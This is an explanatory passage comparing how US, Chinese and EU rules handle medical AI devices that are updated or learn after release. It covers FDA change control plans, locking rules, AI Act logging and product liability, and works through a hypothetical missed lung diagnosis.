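The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has given makers the option of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) instead. The maker lists future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

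The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued in August 2025), recommends a plan in three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA's 2024 guidance of the same title explains each part in detail.

The description of modifications lists a few specific changes, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner or improving results for one group of patients. The maker must be able to test each change, and the device must keep its intended use. In an FDA example reported by Healthcare Dive, intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the maker could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, but would need a new application to make it predict instability in advance.

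The description also states how each change will reach the device. A manual change involves a person's input, review or decision, while software makes an automatic change by itself. The FDA also calls automatic changes "continuous learning", in a passage reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). A global change is the same on every device, and a local one depends on the hospital or the patient. For the lung tool, the combinations could look like this:

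| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Engineers retrain the tool once a year and send every hospital the same version | Engineers retrain a separate version on each hospital's overrides |
| Automatic | One model learns from all hospitals' overrides, and software distributes each update | Each hospital's copy learns from its own radiologists |

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, even continuous ones, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. It also wants makers to explain which local conditions justify any local changes.

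The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the maker will collect new data, keep test cases out of training and establish the right answers.
- Retraining practices state which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.
- Performance evaluation sets the tests and the pass marks in advance.
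- Update procedures cover installation, notices to users and monitoring after release.

Data management is likely to be the hardest component for a tool that learns from approvals and overrides. The FDA asks whether the maker uses the best available process for determining the correct answer, and a radiologist's click on the tool's suggestion would seldom qualify.

In the performance evaluation, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates, while comparing it with the last version protects recent gains. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

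The protection depends on which pass marks the maker proposes. Version 5 made fewer errors overall than version 4, so it would pass a test of total errors even though it made more errors on patients over 70. The FDA recommends test data that represent patients of different ages, but the plan would stop version 5 only if the plan included a separate pass mark for older patients.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Officials explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* webinar (2025) that it should compare the device with each change to the unmodified device, then consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, accepting a new scanner and lowering the alarm threshold can each be harmless alone but produce many false alarms together.

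The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread to other products. Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later modified under the plan, unless the modified version has received its own clearance.

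A maker that departs from its plan may need a new application for the change. Selling the changed device without a required application would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction.

### What users learn about a new version

The FDA recommends that labelling tell users that a device contains machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the maker should describe what it changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary of the 2025 text, mentions release notes and a version history as ways to inform users. The labelling should also cover changes specific to one site.

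Good labelling could have helped the radiologist who approved version 5's output. If the release notes had reported that this version made more errors in patients over 70, she would have had a reason to read their scans carefully instead of only glancing at them. A version history is less useful to an investigator, because it shows when each version became available but not which one processed a particular scan.

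Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those plans, 90% listed modifications, 83% described a modification protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among the plans that described notification, 33% relied on notices in the software's interface and 18% on release notes. Most (70%) relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a busy radiologist is much less likely to see than a notice on the screen.

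Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and think makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Timing probably explains some of the low uptake, since the FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023 and did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Some makers may also not have planned any major changes.

### Has the FDA authorised a device that learns in use?

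In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. That is probably still true, but the evidence is indirect. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions no such device, and Afdideh and colleagues (2026) describe marketed devices as generally locked. The FDA's public records are of limited help because, although a database entry for an MRI product (FDA, 2026) has a field for whether the agency authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a "yes" would not show whether the updates were automatic.

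GE HealthCare can release some updates to MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines parts of the body on scans to help plan radiotherapy, without applying to the FDA again. The updates must be covered by a plan, which the company's June announcement describes as a framework for introducing future model updates, including models for more parts of the body (GE HealthCare, 2026). The announcement does not describe a model that adjusts itself as doctors correct its outlines, although the headline of an August article on the clearance, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), calls the product "self-updating".

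The FDA also published a discussion paper that month, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it authorises nothing. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, rather than online learning. By September, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, according to MedTech Dive.

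Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these devices can evolve through changes to the underlying model, the prompts or the user interface. Many run on another company's model, which makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself. A device maker could keep perfect records of its own software and still be unable to explain an output if the model's supplier had changed something.

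In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies a related gap in the US quality rules. The rules require new checks when a device's design changes after release, but a generative device may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA is considering regular benchmark tests and clinician reviews of sampled outputs. It may also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, although Lenz finds that the agency has been reluctant to do so in the past.

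### China's locked algorithms

The 2026 paper on China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, describes a simpler rule. An algorithm must stay locked while hospitals use it. The maker can retrain it elsewhere, but a significant change in performance counts as a major change, which the regulator must approve before release.

The maker has to wait for approval of a much better model, just as for a worse one, because an improvement is also a change in performance. If the maker compared each version only with its predecessor, a series of small changes could escape review, as in bio-creep.

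### Feedback loops and planned changes in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in dealing with feedback loops directly. Under Article 15, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

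The rule fits error amplification well but averted outcomes less well, because a correct warning is not a biased output, yet retraining on the resulting record can still damage the model. It is also unclear whether a locked tool "continues to learn" if its maker retrains it once a year on users' overrides. The sensible reading would include yearly retraining, since it creates the same loop as continuous learning.

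Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. For a medical tool, it does not specify a hash of the parameters, the raw score or most other fields in a good decision record. A maker could therefore log when the tool ran and which warnings it gave, but leave out what an engineer would need to replay a decision.

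Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

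The exception resembles a PCCP, but the Act contains much less detail about how to test each new version. Under both, the maker must define the permitted changes in advance. A promise that the model will "improve with use" would not be enough, because nobody could check whether a later change was within the plan.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, the requirements do not yet bind the maker of the lung tool.

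Even then, these rules will not cover many of the fastest-learning systems. Code completion and video recommendation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 12 may not require logs for a tool that changes every two hours, although it does for a medical device that changes once a year.

### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines when a maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. It expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left room for dispute about whether software was a product.

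A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

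In practice, this addresses much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the directive does not require anyone to be at fault. The company that chose to sell a learning product pays for the harm its defects cause. A maker may still have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries may restrict that defence.

Under the 1985 directive, makers could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including updates. Makers can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe, so locking a model does not rule out liability.

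The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

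### One missed diagnosis under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the missed lung scarring, as if each were already in force for the tool.

| Rules | Records that should exist | Who holds them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quality rules and a PCCP | Tests of version 5 against earlier versions, and notices to users | Maker | The device's expected life, and at least two years from release |
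| China's locking rule | The application, if version 5 was a major change | Maker and regulator | The locking rule sets none |
| AI Act: technical documentation | The system's design, test results and planned changes | Maker | Ten years from release |
| AI Act: logs | Events that the tool recorded automatically | Maker or hospital, depending on who controls the logs | Six months |
| Product Liability Directive | No new records, but a court can order disclosure of existing ones | Maker, or another company the patient sues | None |

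The US period comes from the quality regulation that the FDA cites in its 2024 guidance. In February 2026, a new regulation replaced that one and adopted ISO 13485, an international standard with a similar minimum period. Under another standard, IEC 62304, makers archive released medical software for at least its defined lifetime. A maker that follows IEC 62304 should still have version 5 and could run it again on the man's scan.

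The US records should show whether the maker tested version 5 on patients over 70 and what the maker told hospitals. The records don't have to include the score of 0.41 that version 5 gave this man. The hospital probably still has the scan, but it may not have the exact input if the software cropped or resized the scan.

In China, locking makes the version easier to identify. If the hospital ran one version at a time and recorded when it installed each one, the date of the scan is enough to tell which version was used. But the rule does not ensure that anyone kept the tool's output, or that version 5 still exists.

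Under the AI Act, the maker would still have its technical documentation when the man asked, but the maker and the hospital could both have deleted the logs six months earlier. Other laws may require longer storage, as rules on medical records often do for scans and reports. Without such a rule, the man might learn how the maker designed version 5 but not what that version reported about him.

The mismatch is worse for liability claims, which the directive generally allows for ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A log kept for six months covers one-twentieth of the shorter period.

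It isn't clear which side the missing log would hurt. The court can order the maker to disclose only evidence the maker has, so a maker that lawfully deleted a log might avoid the presumption that applies when a maker fails to disclose. The man could still argue that proof was excessively difficult, but he would have to show that a defect was likely. His position would be stronger if the tool had never been able to keep the required logs, because the directive's preamble treats that as a breach of a safety rule that can support a presumption of defect.

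The release of version 6 would not prove his case, since under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better product or update came later. His best evidence would be that version 4 flagged his scan, that version 5 did worse on older patients and that nobody warned the radiologist. The maker could reply that version 5 made fewer errors overall, and a court would have to decide whether patients over 70 were entitled to expect that an update would not make the tool less safe for them.

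If version 5 was defective, the radiologist's signature would not reduce what the maker owes the patient, because the directive does not reduce a maker's liability when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from that person or their employer. National negligence law decides whether the radiologist or the hospital is also liable.

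### What locking costs and what it buys

The case against locking a model is that patients suffer from mistakes it could already have learned to avoid. Behdin and colleagues argue that a locked model can also get worse as its surroundings change.

How much locking costs depends on the delay it causes. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 scans a year, and each year of new data would prevent another 20 missed diagnoses per 100,000 scans. Compared with a model that learns instantly and without mistakes, the alternatives would miss this many more cases a year:

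| Schedule | Average delay in using new data | Extra missed diagnoses a year |
|---|---|---|
| An update every three months | 1.5 months | 2.5 |
| An update every year | 6 months | 10 |
| An update every year, after a six-month review | 12 months | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why there are useful options between a frozen model and one that learns all the time. Moving from yearly updates with a long review to quarterly updates under a plan saves 17.5 diagnoses a year. Moving from there to instant learning saves at most 2.5 more, and in practice less, because confirmed diagnoses often take months to arrive. A single bad update could easily lose more diagnoses than that.

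The case for locking a model is that people can test a fixed version before they rely on it, learn where it fails, and run it again after a complaint. If the model changes after every approval or override, the version whose tests the regulator reviewed is soon no longer in use. Locking also gives each release a clear decision-maker, since somebody has to decide to replace version 4 with version 5.

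For most medical tools, the argument for locking the system between tested releases is therefore stronger than the argument for continuous learning, provided releases are reasonably frequent. Continuous learning would be easier to justify where outcomes arrive within minutes, conditions change quickly and a wrong output does little harm. A PCCP suits medical tools because it shortens the wait for a new version without removing the tests.

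But locking a model provides accountability only if the maker keeps the old versions and a record of their outputs. A maker can do the same for an adaptive model. Of the rules considered here, the AI Act's logging duty comes closest to requiring such a record, but its six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short when a patient's disease takes a year to show.
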